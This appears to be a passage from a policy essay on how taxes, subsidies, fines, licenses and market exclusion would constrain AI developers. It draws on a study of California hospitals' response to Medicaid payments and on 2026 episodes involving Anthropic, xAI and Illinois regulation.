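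Jensen and colleagues also considered charging developers different prices. Subsidizing a developer that thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rivals think usually reduces the danger, but subsidizing one that thinks it is only slightly harder often increases it. A government that wanted to favor developers with the right kind of mission would therefore need to know a lot about what each one believed. Developers can't enter or leave the market in this model, so it can't predict which ones a higher price would drive out.

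### Hospitals that responded to money

In 1990, California created a program that paid hospitals extra for treating poor people. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It then received between $240 and $1,052 for each day of a Medicaid patient's stay, depending on how far above the threshold it was. A typical hospital just below the threshold could gain about $3 million the following year by attracting a few more poor patients.

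*Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending* (Duggan, 2000) used the program to compare how 397 commercial, nonprofit and government-owned hospitals responded to the same financial incentive. The program led commercial hospitals above the threshold or not far below it to admit about 540 more Medicaid patients a year. Nonprofits responded at least as strongly, and government hospitals didn't respond. Between 1990 and 1995, government hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from 42.5% to 29.3%, as both kinds of private hospital attracted patients who had become profitable. Uninsured patients, who brought in no daily payment, became more concentrated in government hospitals.

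Duggan's explanation is that government hospitals couldn't keep the money. Local governments cut their hospitals' subsidies by about $100 for every $100 the hospitals received from the program. Economists call this a soft budget constraint. The owner absorbs an organization's gains or losses, so its managers have little financial reason to change what they do. Private hospitals, both nonprofit and for-profit, kept what they earned.

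The study suggests that a firm limit on an organization's budget may matter more than its motive, but this may not apply to organizations with a strong sense of mission. Private nonprofit and commercial hospitals both mostly added the extra money to their financial assets, and neither spent it on better care for the poor. Duggan concluded that the people running nonprofits were no more altruistic than those running commercial hospitals. If so, the nonprofits may have responded to money because they had little sense of mission. The program also offered a reward, and managers might respond differently to a penalty.

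A later study by Duggan and co-authors followed government hospitals that private owners took over. SIEPR reports that admissions fell by 8.5% and full-time staff by 8% on average. A new owner brings new goals as well as a new budget, so this study can't separate their effects.

Duggan's results are compatible with the earlier finding that nonprofit hospitals were slow to cut capacity when demand fell, because a hospital with no shareholders to satisfy can survive on a low return and still want an extra $3 million. Similarly, a mission-driven developer might outlast its commercial rivals under a profit tax and still respond to a later fine or subsidy.

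A richer parent company can cover a developer's fines, much as a government can cover its hospital's losses, but the parent's managers would still have to explain the loss to their shareholders and could order the developer to change its conduct. A developer's budget constrains it least when one person controls both the developer and the money, and cares more about winning than about the cost.

### Orders, licenses and bans

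On June 12, 2026, the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company withdrew both models from all customers to make sure it complied. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported the shutdown shortly after midnight.

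Anthropic obeyed the order but thought it was a mistake. The government had told the company about a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic believed that other companies' models could already do what this workaround allowed. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new frontier models.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other commitments, according to DW. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

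Anthropic kept its limits on military use in February, at some risk to its revenue, but obeyed a legal order within hours in June. One would expect this of a developer that cares about more than money but does not want to break the law.

A purely commercial company would probably have obeyed too. The order also required much less than giving up a mission, since it restricted who could use two finished models but didn't forbid Anthropic to train new ones. In its statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was fair and based on technical facts. A developer ordered to stop building AI altogether might react differently.

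Exclusion from the race works as a penalty whether a developer wants a fortune, power or prestige, because an excluded developer loses its chance of winning any of them. Suppose that skipping a safety test raises a developer's chance of winning from 25% to 30%, but that the government excludes any developer it catches. If the chance of being caught is one in six, skipping the test leaves the developer with five-sixths of a 30% chance of winning, or 25%, so it gains nothing. If the chance of being caught is any higher, it does better to run the test.

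Personal penalties can work in a similar way. A company can often reimburse an executive's fine, but it can't serve the executive's prison sentence or lift a court's ban on holding a particular job. A ban on running an AI company would be especially hard on a founder who wants to control the technology personally, but would matter less to one who is devoted to a cause and could hand over to a successor with the same beliefs.

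Government limits on chip purchases would restrain even owners who could afford to pay any tax on computing power and carry on.

A license, by contrast, can work like a fee if the only penalty for operating without it is a fine. Illinois bars frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. KPMG lists the penalty for failing to file as $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges. A developer that preferred secrecy could therefore operate for a year for little more than $365,000, unless the state also went to court to stop it.

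### Developers that resist or relocate

People who would give up a fortune for a cause might also defy an order or move abroad to escape it. If so, bans and licenses could fail to stop the developers that fines don't deter.

xAI, which Elon Musk controls, gave way on a product feature despite its defiant tone. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked its chatbot, Grok, because people were using it to make sexualized images of women and children. When the Associated Press asked xAI for comment, it received an automated reply that said "Legacy Media Lies", according to Fortune (2026). Yet within days, Musk's social network X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to show them undressed, according to *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X's Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images* (Abo Marq, 2026). Other countries had complained too, so the blocks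 may not have caused the change.

Whether a developer would move abroad depends on its mission. A founder who wants the United States to lead in AI can't easily pursue that goal from another country, but one who thinks no government should restrain AI has a strong reason to leave. Commercial companies may also move to wherever taxes are lowest.

A government can make it difficult for a developer to relocate. The June restrictions required a license for any export of the two models, so Anthropic couldn't legally have taken them abroad without one. Other governments can also act against a developer wherever it is based. The EU can restrict access to its market, which would hurt a company that needs European customers or wants everyone to use its AI. A developer that kept its models for its own use would be hurt less, but it would have no sales revenue and would need an exceptionally rich owner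 or a government willing to support it.

Secret violations may be a greater danger than open defiance, because a developer that believes it is saving the world could justify hiding a skipped test. Illinois will require independent annual audits from 2028, and the EU can inspect models itself. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation up to $10 million in fiscal year 2026, and they suggest using taxes on AI to pay for better oversight. A profit tax that raised $1 billion a year could provide a hundred times as much. If that money raised the chance of catching a skipped test from one in ten to one in five, the threat of exclusion in the earlier example would begin to deter developers of every kind.
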